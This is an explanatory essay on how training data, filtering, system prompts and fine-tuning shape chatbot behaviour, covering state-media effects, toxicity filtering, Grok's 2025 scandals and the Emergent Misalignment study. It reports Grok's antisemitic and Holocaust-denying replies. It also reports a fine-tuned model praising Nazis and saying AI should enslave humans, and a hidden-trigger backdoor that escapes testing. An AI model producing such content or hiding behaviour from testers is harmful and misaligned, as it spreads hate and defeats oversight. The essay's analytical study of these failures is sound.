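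The model retrained on only 6,400 scripted articles gave the more favourable answer in nearly 80% of comparisons in Chinese. If the retraining had no effect, the figure would have been about 50%. That figure doesn't measure how much more favourable the answers were, since a slightly warmer adjective could decide a comparison.

Some of the changes were large, though. When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on ordinary web pages both said it was. The model trained on unscripted state-controlled news denied it and described a hybrid system. The model trained on scripted news replied that China is a democratic country whose socialist system "fully reflects people's democracy".

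Of the six studies, only this one changed the training data and measured the result, so only it establishes that state media cause more favourable answers. Training on ordinary web pages also made the answers more favourable, but by less, and unscripted state-controlled news fell in between. The effect of state media was therefore not just a result of training on more Chinese text.

The experiment doesn't show how large the effect is in ChatGPT or Claude. Llama 2's original training data contained very little Chinese, so a few thousand articles may have affected it unusually strongly. The model was also trained on those articles last, and text seen late in training tends to influence a model more. Every document in the scripted batch was propaganda, whereas only about one in 61 Chinese documents in CulturaX matched state-coordinated media.

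The effect spread to other languages. It was strongest in traditional Chinese and Japanese and weaker in Korean, which matches how many tokens each shares with the simplified Chinese of the articles. It also appeared in English, but was greatest when the question was in Chinese. If commercial models had learned from similar text, they should also be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English.

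### The same question in two languages

In the fourth study, Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English. They translated the answers so that each pair was in one language, and nine research assistants chose the answer more favourable to its subject without knowing which language each was originally in. The assistants chose the answer originally written in Chinese 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time for questions about other countries, where guessing would give about 50%.

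The team repeated this on a larger scale with language models as judges. The answer to the question asked in Chinese was more favourable to China in 72.6% of comparisons for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o, and in 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude Opus. In both pairs the percentage was higher for the more capable model, so greater capability alone doesn't seem to remove the difference between languages.

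The researchers had written these questions themselves, and real users might ask about other things. The fifth study therefore used 822 questions that people had typed into ChatGPT and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites, all mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. The models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese.

These two studies show that changing the language of a question changes the answer, but not why. One possible explanation is state media in the training data. Another is that Chinese speakers write more warmly about China for their own reasons. A third is that fine-tuning, which has mostly been in English, works differently in Chinese.

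Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea when asked in Chinese, but showed no clear pattern for the United States or Britain. This is some evidence that the models weren't just more polite in Chinese, which should have benefited all four countries. Friendly coverage of Russia and North Korea in Chinese state media would explain the difference, but so would friendly attitudes among Chinese people.

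Waight and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. R1's answer was more favourable to China than GPT-4o's for 99% of questions, regardless of the language of the question. OpenAI and DeepSeek can train on much the same web pages, so a gap that large is probably due partly to choices DeepSeek made, or to the rules it has to follow in China.

### Press freedom in 37 countries

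If state control of the media affects chatbots, it should do so outside China too. The sixth study covered 37 countries where at least 70% of the national language's speakers live. This excluded languages such as Spanish, in which no single government controls most of the news. The researchers asked four models 4,941 questions about these countries' leaders and institutions, in English and in the local language.

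The less press freedom a country had, the more strongly answers in the local language favoured its government compared with answers in English. In the countries with the freest media, answers in the two languages were similarly favourable, or those in the local language were slightly less so. The pattern didn't appear when the researchers used the same languages to ask about the United States or China, so answers in those languages aren't more favourable to governments in general.

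This is only a correlation. Countries with little press freedom differ from Norway or Denmark in many other ways, and some of their languages have very little text on the web. In a small language, a government's press releases could make up much of the available text even without censorship. Waight and colleagues expect the influence to be strongest where an institution produces a lot of consistently worded text in a language that is rare online. They found signs of a similar effect with countries' vaccination schedules, which have little to do with propaganda.

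Roberts says in UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say* that the study's findings aren't evidence that AI companies wanted to please these governments, or that the governments had chatbots in mind. But governments now have a reason to think about chatbots when they publish.

### Newer models

By the time the paper came out in May 2026, companies had replaced most of the models in it. The researchers therefore repeated three of the studies on newer models and published the results on a website. Its *Model Audit* page compares answers in Chinese and English from nine models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. All nine were more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

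DeepSeek V4 Pro's English answers were already strongly favourable to China, which left little room for its Chinese answers to be more so. The Chinese answer was more favourable in only 59% of comparisons, but this small gap is not a sign of balance. *Cross-Model Audit* avoids this problem by comparing different models in the same language. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages, with about 40 times the odds of the average model.

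The new results aren't directly comparable with the old ones, because the researchers changed how they treated refusals. In the paper, refusals mostly went to the judges and usually lost to a real answer. The website's results exclude any question that a model refused in either language. This removed 23.8% of the questions for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 22.5% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and these may well have been the most sensitive questions.

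*Cross-National Audit* repeats the study of 37 countries and finds the same link with press freedom. Refusal rates varied even more here, from 2.5% of questions for GPT-5.5 to 33.6% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The newer models also completed more of the state-media phrases from memory, according to *Memorization Evidence*. Part of the increase could come from the test, because the researchers told the newer models to continue the text without comment and allowed them longer answers, which gave them more chances to produce a match.

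The studies repeated on the newest commercial models did not include the experiment with extra pretraining, because outsiders can't continue the pretraining of GPT-5.5 or Claude. The causal evidence therefore still comes from small Llama models. The evidence about current products consists of gaps and correlations consistent with that cause.

### Criticism from censored text

These findings seem at first to make BabyQ's "No" harder to explain. If state media make a chatbot's answers more favorable to the government, a bot exposed to censored Chinese text should have said it loved the Communist Party.

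But censored text changes how often a model gives each answer and seldom removes one completely. In the mayor example, press releases and deletions raised "Yes" to 71%, but more than a quarter of the people asking in the local language still got "No". The Chinese web is also far from uniform. Even for the political keywords with the most matches in CulturaX, about three quarters of the documents didn't match state-coordinated media. Most of those were probably neutral or influenced by the state in ways the search couldn't detect, but some would have been sarcastic or angry.

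Even a rare reply can cause a scandal on a popular service. If censorship had reduced the chance of a disloyal reply to one in a thousand and 100,000 people on QQ had asked, about 100 of them would have received one. Those people would have been much more likely to post a screenshot than the people who got an ordinary reply.

Deleting text can make a model's answers less predictable. Yang and Roberts found that the vectors didn't reflect a clear attitude to dissidents when there was little text about them. Similarly, if censors remove every casual discussion of whether people love the party, a model has no patriotic answer to copy. It has to rely on similar questions, such as whether people love their boss, and the usual answer to that may be "No". State media wouldn't necessarily help, because newspapers rarely contain questions answered in the style of a teenager chatting on QQ.

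The unpatriotic replies are therefore only weak evidence that BabyQ had learned from foreign text, although such text would have made them more likely.

All this assumes that BabyQ composed its replies with a language model, which its developer never confirmed. If it picked them from a database, as many chatbots did in 2017, censorship would have protected it even less. If the censors had missed a single "No" that fit the question better than thousands of patriotic replies did, BabyQ could have given that answer every time somebody asked.

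## Removing offensive text before training

Developers of language models delete text too, usually to keep their products civil. They can use blocklists and classifiers, or leave out whole sources, such as a forum with a bad reputation. Cleaner data would probably have prevented some of the replies behind the BabyQ, Tay and Lee Luda scandals, but filters are much better at finding slurs than at finding ordinary words that offend in context.

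### Blocklists

The best-studied blocklist is the one used to filter C4, a large collection of English web pages from April 2019. This public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words" was originally compiled to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. The filter deleted the whole page if it contained even one listed word.

Consider two sentences on two different web pages:

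- "The clinic answers questions about sex during pregnancy."
- "People like you should never have been let into this country."

The word "sex" is on the list, so the filter deletes the clinic's entire page, however long and useful it is. The abuse aimed at an immigrant contains no listed word, so the filter keeps it. To catch it, the developer would have to list a word such as "people" or "country", and the filter would then delete much of the web.

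Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist. The blocklist removed 8% of the documents but 21% of the text, reducing the collection from 395 million documents to 365 million and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion. Deleted documents were on average more than three times as long as those that stayed, presumably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word.

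The researchers sorted a sample of 100,000 deleted documents into 50 groups by topic. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the documents, were mainly sexual. Others were about science, medicine, law or politics. Some of the remaining 69% may still have been rightly deleted, since a page about politics can also be abusive.

The list removed 42% of the documents that software classed as African American English and 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those classed as white-aligned English. The software was trained to recognise dialects in tweets, so it may have misclassified many web pages. Part of the gap in removal rates probably comes from slurs that Black speakers have reclaimed and use among themselves.

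After filtering, only 0.07% of C4's documents were in African American English. Based on the removal rates, the share would have been about 0.11% without the blocklist, so the dialect was already almost absent before the blocklist reduced it further.

Documents containing words for sexual orientation were also much more likely to be deleted. Dodge and colleagues read a sample of 50 deleted documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and judged 22% of the "lesbian" documents and 36% of the "gay" ones to be harmless. Most deletions in this small sample were therefore arguably what the list's users wanted, but the harmless documents deleted included discussions of same-sex marriage. The researchers recommend against using blocklists on web text at all.

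Newer web pages show a similar pattern. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested the C4 list, a list of slurs and two classifiers on sentences that mention people's gender or origin. Among sentences that at least one of the four flagged, the C4 list flagged 76.8% of those about transgender people and 48.5% of those about cisgender people (people who aren't transgender). The list of slurs flagged a slightly larger share of the sentences about cisgender people, because it contains no vocabulary about transgender people.

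Two linguistics students then read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that the filters had flagged. The researchers had chosen many of the sentences because the filters disagreed on them, so this figure is not the error rate on ordinary web text. It suggests that disagreement between filters is a good reason for a person to review a sentence.

### Classifiers and thresholds

A classifier scores a whole passage, so it can usually let the clinic's page through. Perspective, for example, gives each text a toxicity score between 0 and 1, and the developer deletes everything above a chosen threshold. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, point out that the score estimates how likely readers are to call the text toxic, not how severe the toxicity is. A crude but minor insult can therefore score higher than a politely worded argument for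 persecuting somebody. The sentence about the immigrant might well score in the middle, so whether it stayed would depend on the threshold.

The same threshold can also remove very different amounts of text. Welbl and colleagues kept 85% of C4's documents with a threshold of 0.2. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, kept only 61% of C4 with a threshold of 0.3, which should have removed less. One reason is that their version of C4 had not been filtered with the blocklist first. Another may be that Perspective's owners sometimes change the classifier, so scores from different years aren't strictly comparable.

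Classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled, and they pick up the labellers' mistakes. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) describes two problems with such examples. Labellers who don't know African American English often mistake it for rudeness. Much real abuse also targets minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" appear often in the toxic examples, and the classifier treats the words themselves as signs of toxicity.

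A developer who deletes toxic documents will also lose a fair number of novels. Longpre and colleagues examined the Pile, a text collection drawn from 22 sources, and found that its books had the most profane and sexual content but also some of the best writing.

### Choosing sources

Leaving out a whole source is simple and doesn't require the developer to score any documents. *RealToxicityPrompts* is only weak evidence that this reduces toxicity, because its comparison used CTRL, a model trained on mixed text and set to write like Wikipedia, rather than a model trained without the other sources. However, *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021) cites it as finding that models trained only on Wikipedia are less toxic.

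Longpre and colleagues tested the effect of removing data by training a model of 1.5 billion parameters on the full Pile and nine more on versions that each lacked one group of sources. Removing books reduced toxic output by 6.2%, and removing web pages that Reddit users had recommended reduced it by 5.2%. Each of these groups made up 7% of the data. Removing a group that included chat logs, emails and a discussion site made almost no difference, and removing Wikipedia increased toxic output by 4.2%. They trained each model only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

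Filtering with a classifier worked better than removing whole sources and deleted less text. Removing the 2.6% of the Pile that the Perspective classifier scored as most toxic reduced toxic output by 9.2%. Removing whole sources is wasteful because most text in a "bad" source is harmless, and it misses the harmful text in "good" sources.

### How much cleaner the output gets

Longpre and colleagues also trained models on the version of C4 without a blocklist, filtered to different degrees. They tested the models on openings from *RealToxicityPrompts* and then fine-tuned them to recognise toxic text and to answer questions. The last two columns of the table give the percentage change from the model trained on the full dataset.

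| Filter | Text kept | Toxic output, harmless opening | Toxic output, toxic opening | Recognising toxicity | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 41.8% | 84.6% | 0 | 0 |
| Threshold 0.9 | 94.9% | 40.3% | 81.1% | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Threshold 0.7 | 85.8% | 34.8% | 71.3% | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Threshold 0.5 | 75.8% | 30.0% | 65.2% | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Threshold 0.3 | 60.8% | 19.8% | 55.0% | −5.2 | −2.7 |
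| C4 blocklist | 78.6% | 31.8% | 74.7% | −1.8 | not reported |
| Least toxic text removed | 92.2% | 49.6% | 87.8% | +1.4 | +1.7 |

Filtering clearly reduces the toxic text that models produce, but it also makes them somewhat worse at recognising toxicity. This matters if the company later wants the model to notice when a user is abusive. The model trained with the *least* toxic text removed, instead of the most toxic, was the best at recognising toxicity and also answered questions better, despite having less training data.

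The blocklist performed better than its reputation suggests. It cut toxic output after harmless openings nearly as much as a threshold of 0.5 did, although it did less well after toxic ones. Averaged over all the tests of toxic output, including one on gender, race and religion, it was about as effective as a threshold of 0.7, which deleted only two thirds as much text as the blocklist.

Filtering for well-written text can make a model's output more toxic. When Longpre and colleagues kept only pages that resembled Wikipedia and books, models trained on those pages answered questions better, but their output became 7% to 11% more toxic.

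Stricter filters bring diminishing returns. Welbl and colleagues trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on C4 and measured how often at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt was toxic. For harmless prompts, the rate was 44% without further filtering. It fell to 28% when they deleted 15% of the documents, 20% when they deleted 43%, and 17% when they deleted 78%.

Filtering the model's output reduced the rate further, to 5%, without deleting any of this text. The model trained on all of C4 wrote up to four continuations, and a separate classifier chose an acceptable one or, if none was acceptable, the least toxic. Combining this output filter with the strictest data filter brought the rate down to 1%.

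Both studies share a weakness: they used Perspective both to choose which text to delete and to score the results, so any blind spot it had would affect both steps. Welbl and colleagues therefore also had people rate the output, and the raters agreed that filtering had made it less toxic. But with the strictest measures, most of the continuations that still scored as highly toxic were false alarms. Of the strictest model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Filtering harder to lower the scores further would mostly have taught the model to avoid the subject.

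### Who bears the cost

The model trained on the remaining 22% of documents predicted C4's text only about as well as an ordinary model less than a third of its size (417 million parameters). Its accuracy at guessing the last word of a passage fell from 50.1% to 34.9%, and few developers would accept such losses to remove a few more insults.

The damage also differed between groups. Before filtering, the model predicted text about male and female actors almost equally well, but afterwards it was worse at text about the women than text about the men. Its predictions also worsened more for text about Hispanic Americans than for text about European Americans, and more for tweets in African American English than for those in white-aligned English.

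Xu and colleagues found a similar imbalance in GPT-2 medium (about 350 million parameters). They measured perplexity, which rises as the model gives less probability to the words people actually wrote. If perplexity doubles, the model is giving those words about half as much probability on average. One method of steering the model away from toxicity multiplied perplexity by 2.1 for harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 for harmless tweets that mentioned minorities.

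Xu and colleagues didn't filter any pretraining text in that experiment, though people often use it as an argument against cleaning training data. They tested further training on non-toxic text, two ways of steering the model while it writes, and an output filter. The result is still relevant because all four methods depend on labelled examples with the same biases. They give a real example, Microsoft's later chatbot Zo, which would discuss Christianity but not Islam.

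*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), a study of very small language models, provides better evidence that toxic text itself causes harm. About 3.4% of the sentences in the models' training data were toxic or hateful. Deleting these sentences significantly reduced the models' social biases and slightly hurt their performance. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences hurt performance equally but reduced bias less. Removing toxicity therefore reduced bias, and the drop in performance came from having less text.

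If so, rewriting the sentences should be better than deleting them. In the same study, another language model rewrote the toxic sentences politely, which slightly improved performance but did little to reduce bias. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) reports that training on rewritten text substantially reduced toxic output with almost no loss on other tasks. The two studies measured different things, and a stereotype can survive a polite rewrite.

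### Keeping some of the bad text

Nearly all chatbots get further training or other correction after pretraining, and their behaviour after that is what matters to users. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue that a model is easier to correct if its pretraining data included some toxic text. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on the same amount of C4 plus enough 4chan posts to make up between 0% and 25% of the training data. 4chan is the message board whose users had attacked Tay.

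Their explanation is geometric. Researchers can often find a direction in a model's internal numbers that corresponds to a concept such as toxicity. Call this direction v, and call the direction for some harmless concept u, both with length 1. Steering the model means subtracting an amount a of v while it writes, which also shifts the harmless concept by

a × (v · u)

Subtracting 10 units of toxicity also removes 8 units of the other concept if the overlap v · u is 0.8, but only 2 if it is 0.2. Li and colleagues trained toy models on more concepts than the models could represent separately. They found that a rare concept overlapped heavily with others, and that the overlap shrank as they added examples of it. A model that has seen very little abuse may therefore be unable to represent it separately from other concepts, in which case any attempt to suppress it will damage another concept too.

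The table shows how toxic the Olmo models' output was on a test about minorities, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Correction after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Fine-tuning on people's or models' preferences | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
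| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Without correction, training on 4chan text made the model worse. With correction, the model trained on it did better every time than the one trained without it, although the gain was under two points when the correction was ordinary fine-tuning. For most methods, results were best when 4chan text made up about 10% of the training data, and adding more made them worse.

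The figure of 2.6 looks better than it is, because steering that strongly also damaged the model's general ability to predict text, more than it did for the clean model. Weak steering is a fairer comparison, since it reduced that ability about equally in both models. The model trained with 4chan text also resisted deliberate attacks slightly better when strongly steered, with 38.5% of 200 attacks succeeding instead of 46%, though a gap of that size could be chance.

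This result is not a reason to train on 4chan, because the "clean" text was C4, which had already been filtered with a blocklist. Most web text already contains some abuse to learn from. The approach also requires the correction to stay in place. When a company publishes a model for anyone to modify, people can easily remove the correction and get the ruder model.

Newer work partly supports Li and colleagues. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that adding invented documents about well-behaved AI systems improved a model's behaviour more than only deleting discussion of badly behaved ones. The paper endorses the view that models benefit from seeing toxic text, though its experiments tested a different kind of bad behaviour. The BabyLM result suggests the opposite, but both findings could be right because that study measured the effect of pretraining, not how easily a later correction worked.

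### Whether filtered material stays out

Deleting text works better for specialist knowledge. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some without text related to biological weapons. A blocklist flagged documents with at least two technical terms. The strictest filter deleted every flagged document, about 8% of the main training documents, while a less strict one used a classifier to check some of them first.

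The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects, but on one type of test about the forbidden subject they scored no better than guessing. When the researchers fine-tuned them on up to 300 million tokens of the missing material, the filtered models resisted learning it for more than ten times as long as models whose makers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training.

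The filtered models could still learn the removed material later, though. In tests on models of a billion parameters, *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) found that filtering out medical text worked much better when the model was also trained against that text while it learned everything else. An attacker then needed over 20 times as much medical text to bring the model up to the level of an unfiltered one, so filtering alone is a modest obstacle by comparison.

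Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information it is given later. When O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer to a question, the model used the passage well. A chatbot that searches the web can therefore find and repeat what its developer removed from the training data.

Filtering seems to work less well against toxicity than against knowledge of viruses. O'Brien and colleagues tested another team's models, which had been trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content, and found that these models didn't consistently resist later tampering better than unfiltered ones. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness. This is still a hypothesis, but it makes sense, because a model can form an insult from ordinary words such as "people", "like", "you" and "disgusting",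 while nobody can work out a laboratory procedure from general reading.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that models learned to refuse medical questions more reliably when developers had removed only the medical tokens from each document than when they had removed whole documents. The paper suggests that a model can easily separate medical words it has hardly seen from everything else. Toxic text is harder to separate because it mostly consists of words the model has also seen in harmless sentences.

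### Which replies cleaner data would have stopped

Whether a filter could have helped depends on the reply's wording and how the chatbot came to produce it. The judgements in this table are valid only if the reported replies are genuine.

| Reply | Could filtering the stored or training text have stopped it? |
|---|---|
| Lee Luda's racial slur | Yes. A list of slurs would have removed the message from the reply database |
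| Lee Luda's "Yuck, I really hate them" | Only with a strict filter, which would also delete harmless complaints |
| Yuanbao's obscenity about a user's mother | Perhaps. Filtering would have made it rarer, but an output filter would have been cheaper |
| The slogans Tay repeated on command | No. The users supplied the words |
| The 360 watch's insults to Chinese people | No, if the watch fetched them from a website as its maker said |
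| XiaoIce's "My China dream is to go to America" | Only with a political filter. No word in it is rude |
| BabyQ's "No" | Hardly. The word is harmless and the bot needs it |

Cleaner data would have helped most with Luda, and Scatter Lab had much less excuse than the developer of a large language model. Removing every message with a slur from its reply database would have done little harm to the bot, which could easily have worked with 99 million replies instead of 100 million. XiaoIce's developers did filter their database.

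Toxicity filtering is impractical for a reply like BabyQ's "No," because a threshold low enough to catch it would also delete nearly everything else. A developer could instead delete every exchange in which somebody says they don't love the Communist Party, but the bot could still reuse a "No" that answered a different question.

Finding those exchanges would also take a different kind of filter from the ones developers normally use on English web text. Stranisci and colleagues took sentences that none of their four pretraining filters had flagged and ran them through Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier from the Chinese company Alibaba. It placed 22.8% of the sentences it marked as unsafe or doubtful in its category for politically sensitive topics. Software that can look for such text therefore exists, though Alibaba built Qwen3Guard to check prompts and replies.

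A censor can use the same method that a developer uses to filter political text. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that data filtering can suppress chosen information in a model, and that someone who filters a public training dataset can affect other companies' models without those companies knowing. China's rules for chatbots now cover training data as well as replies.

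If O'Brien and colleagues are right about facts and tendencies, a censor who deleted every document about the 1989 protests could leave a chatbot unable to describe them. The chatbot could still give a one-word answer when asked whether it loves the party.

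## Fine-tuning, personas and operators' instructions

Later changes can make a chatbot offensive no matter how carefully its developer cleaned the web text used to train it. Companies keep altering their chatbots after pretraining, sometimes through weeks of fine-tuning and sometimes by adding a sentence to the system prompt. In 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok caused two scandals within eight weeks, and xAI blamed both on a few lines of instructions.

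### Grok and South Africa

On 14 May 2025, a baseball podcast's X account asked Grok about the statistics of the Baltimore Orioles player Gunnar Henderson. Grok's reply brought up "white genocide" in South Africa, the false claim that white South Africans are being systematically exterminated. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) reports that Grok kept returning to the subject for a few hours.

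xAI explained two days later that somebody had made "an unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", which broke the company's rules. xAI did not name the person or publish the wording.

*xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reports that Grok said its prompt required it to "accept the narrative of 'white genocide' in South Africa as real", even when the question was about something else. The article warns that Grok is not a reliable source. Its reply is still better evidence than BabyQ could have given about its blocklist, because a language model receives its system prompt as text and can often repeat it. However, it can also generate a plausible but false prompt that would explain its earlier replies.

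The pattern of the replies supports xAI's explanation. An instruction could easily make a model bring up South African farmers in answer to a question about baseball, for a few hours on one day, and then stop. Training data could hardly do that, though it might lead a model to repeat the claim when someone asks about the farmers.

Grok also questioned the Holocaust death toll that month. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI did not say whether the same change was responsible. It isn't obvious why an instruction about one political topic would affect answers about another.

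xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change in February, when Grok briefly ignored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. After the May episode, the company promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub and to stop employees from changing them without a review, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. It also promised a team that would watch around the clock for bad answers its automated systems had missed. Whoever changed the prompt in May had got around an existing review, so a second rule requiring review would help only if it was harder to evade.

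### Sixteen hours in July

On Friday 4 July 2025, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". By the following Tuesday, Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler", after a character in the video game *Wolfenstein*. The NPR story *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (Michigan Public, 2025) describes Grok's other posts that day.

In one thread, Grok claimed to identify a woman in a screenshot and linked her to an X account that seems to have had nothing to do with her. It accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children in Texas floods, then wrote "Every damn time" about the account's surname, Steinberg. When users asked what that meant, it replied with stereotypes about Jews. Another user asked which twentieth-century figure would best deal with "this problem", and Grok named Hitler. Neo-Nazi accounts also got it to recommend a second Holocaust.

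xAI paused Grok's replies that evening and apologised late on Friday. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) gives the company's account in detail. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update accidentally brought back some "deprecated" instructions, meaning old ones that Grok should no longer have been using. They were active for 16 hours. xAI then ran ablations, which are tests that remove one part of a system at a time, and concluded that three lines were responsible:

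- Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- It should understand the tone, context and language of a post and "Reflect that in your response".
- It should "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging".

According to xAI, these lines led Grok to prioritize engagement over its values and to reinforce any leaning already present in a thread, including hate speech. This is plausible, because Gehman and colleagues found years earlier that language models write more toxic text after a toxic opening, and an instruction to reflect the tone of a post would strengthen that tendency.

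### Whether the instructions were enough

xAI blamed the system prompt and not the underlying language model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. Critics doubted this. The historian Angus Johnston pointed out that in one of the most widely shared threads, Grok had introduced the antisemitism itself and continued while several users objected. Engadget also reports that Grok posted some of the Nazi references without any prompting.

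Johnston's objection is stronger against the claim that Grok merely echoed its users than against the explanation based on all three lines, because a chatbot told to be engaging and unafraid to offend can produce hateful replies without a hateful post to echo. xAI's statement described both effects, but Grok's account afterwards mentioned only the echoing, the more flattering of the two, and called Grok "an unwitting echo for extremist posts".

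The timing is a bigger problem for xAI's explanation. On Sunday 6 July, a day before the update that xAI blamed, TechCrunch reported that Grok was posting complaints about Jewish executives in Hollywood. Something else must already have been contributing to such replies.

NPR suspected a different instruction, which xAI had added that weekend. It told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well supported. xAI removed the line on Tuesday, but The Decoder found almost the same sentence in the repaired prompt, with an added requirement for "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". No comparable outburst followed in the next few weeks, so the line probably didn't cause the scandal by itself, though it may have contributed.

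The model must have contributed too, because none of the suspected instructions mentions Jews, surnames or Hitler. "Every damn time" is a stock antisemitic joke, which Grok must have picked up from its training data or from posts on X. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that the changes seemed to have encouraged Grok to reproduce toxic content it had learned from unfiltered web text. That text may have had some filtering, since most developers filter at least a little, but xAI publishes hardly anything about its data.

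The instructions may well have set off the replies, but they didn't supply the content, so it is misleading to treat the cause as separate from the model. Another company's model might have produced nothing worse than sarcasm when given the same three lines, but nobody seems to have published that comparison.

xAI may also have changed the model itself. Musk had accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" after it said that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. He promised to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" and said he wanted to train Grok on "politically incorrect facts". The Decoder sees the whole affair as a result of Musk's attempts to give Grok his own politics. If xAI had already fine-tuned Grok for this purpose by July, the old instructions would have reached a model that was readier to follow them. But that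 is speculation, because xAI hasn't documented its fine-tuning.

### What xAI changed

xAI deleted the old code, reorganised the surrounding system and published the new prompt. Under the new instructions, Grok should search for sources representing all sides of a controversy and assume that opinions from the media and X are biased. If a user demands a partisan answer to a political question, it may ignore the demand. It should also avoid engaging directly with people who seem to be manipulating it.

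Publishing the prompts was a good idea, but it did not prevent the July episode. The old instructions came in through separate code, and NPR singled out a different line from the ones xAI later blamed. A published prompt reliably shows a chatbot's instructions only if it includes everything given to the model.

Within days, users found that Grok 4, the new version, sometimes answered "Hitler" when they asked for its surname. xAI explained on 15 July that Grok had no surname, so it searched the web and found jokes about MechaHitler. Those jokes came from the first scandal. xAI changed the prompt again.

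In November 2025, Grok wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were designed for disinfection, a standard claim of Holocaust deniers. It later posted a correction. The Associated Press reported that French prosecutors had added the remarks to an existing investigation of X. xAI does not seem to have explained the cause publicly, and this time there was no sudden increase in similar replies to suggest a new instruction.

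### Insecure code and praise for Hitler

A system prompt affects a model only while it is part of the input. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so its effects remain even if the operator deletes every instruction. Fine-tuning can also change the model's replies on subjects that were not in the fine-tuning data.

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. They had removed comments and variable names that would have revealed the flaws, so the data contained no insults, politics or obvious malice.

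The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to code. It sometimes answered that AI should enslave humans. When asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, it sometimes chose leading Nazis and praised them. It also gave sexist answers to a question about men and women. Another model rated the answers and classed 20% of the replies to eight selected questions as misaligned, meaning that they expressed harmful aims or views. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

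The researchers picked those eight questions partly because they drew varied and striking replies, so 20% is a poor estimate of the model's general behavior. On a larger set of questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. An open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, gave misaligned answers to the eight questions about 5% of the time.

Betley and colleagues also trained several other versions to find out what mattered:

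- **Secure code.** Training on similar requests with safe answers produced no misaligned replies, so fine-tuning on code wasn't enough by itself.
- **Insecure code on request.** Here the answers had the same holes, but the user had asked for them for a class on computer security. Misaligned replies almost disappeared.
- **Compliance with harmful requests.** A model trained to accept such requests behaved differently from the one trained on insecure code, which still refused most of them. The misaligned answers therefore weren't just a result of losing its refusals.
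- **A hidden trigger.** A model trained to write insecure code only when a certain marker appeared gave misaligned answers almost only when the marker was present. A developer who tested it without the marker would have noticed very little.

The version with the security class is the most informative. It used the same code and changed only the apparent reason for writing it, so the model must have learned something beyond how to write bad code.

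### Characters in the model

A popular explanation is that a language model learns to write in the voice of many kinds of character, because the web is full of them, and that fine-tuning then makes some characters more likely than others. A simplified calculation shows how fine-tuning on bad code could do this.

Suppose a model can write as either a helpful programmer or a malicious one, and the odds are 999 to 1 in favour of the helpful one. The helpful programmer leaves an unmentioned security hole in one answer in 100, and the malicious one does so in half of all answers. Each insecure example is then 50 times as likely to come from the malicious programmer, and it multiplies the odds accordingly:

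| Insecure examples seen | Odds, malicious to helpful |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 999 |
| 1 | about 1 to 20 |
| 2 | about 2.5 to 1 |
| 3 | about 125 to 1 |

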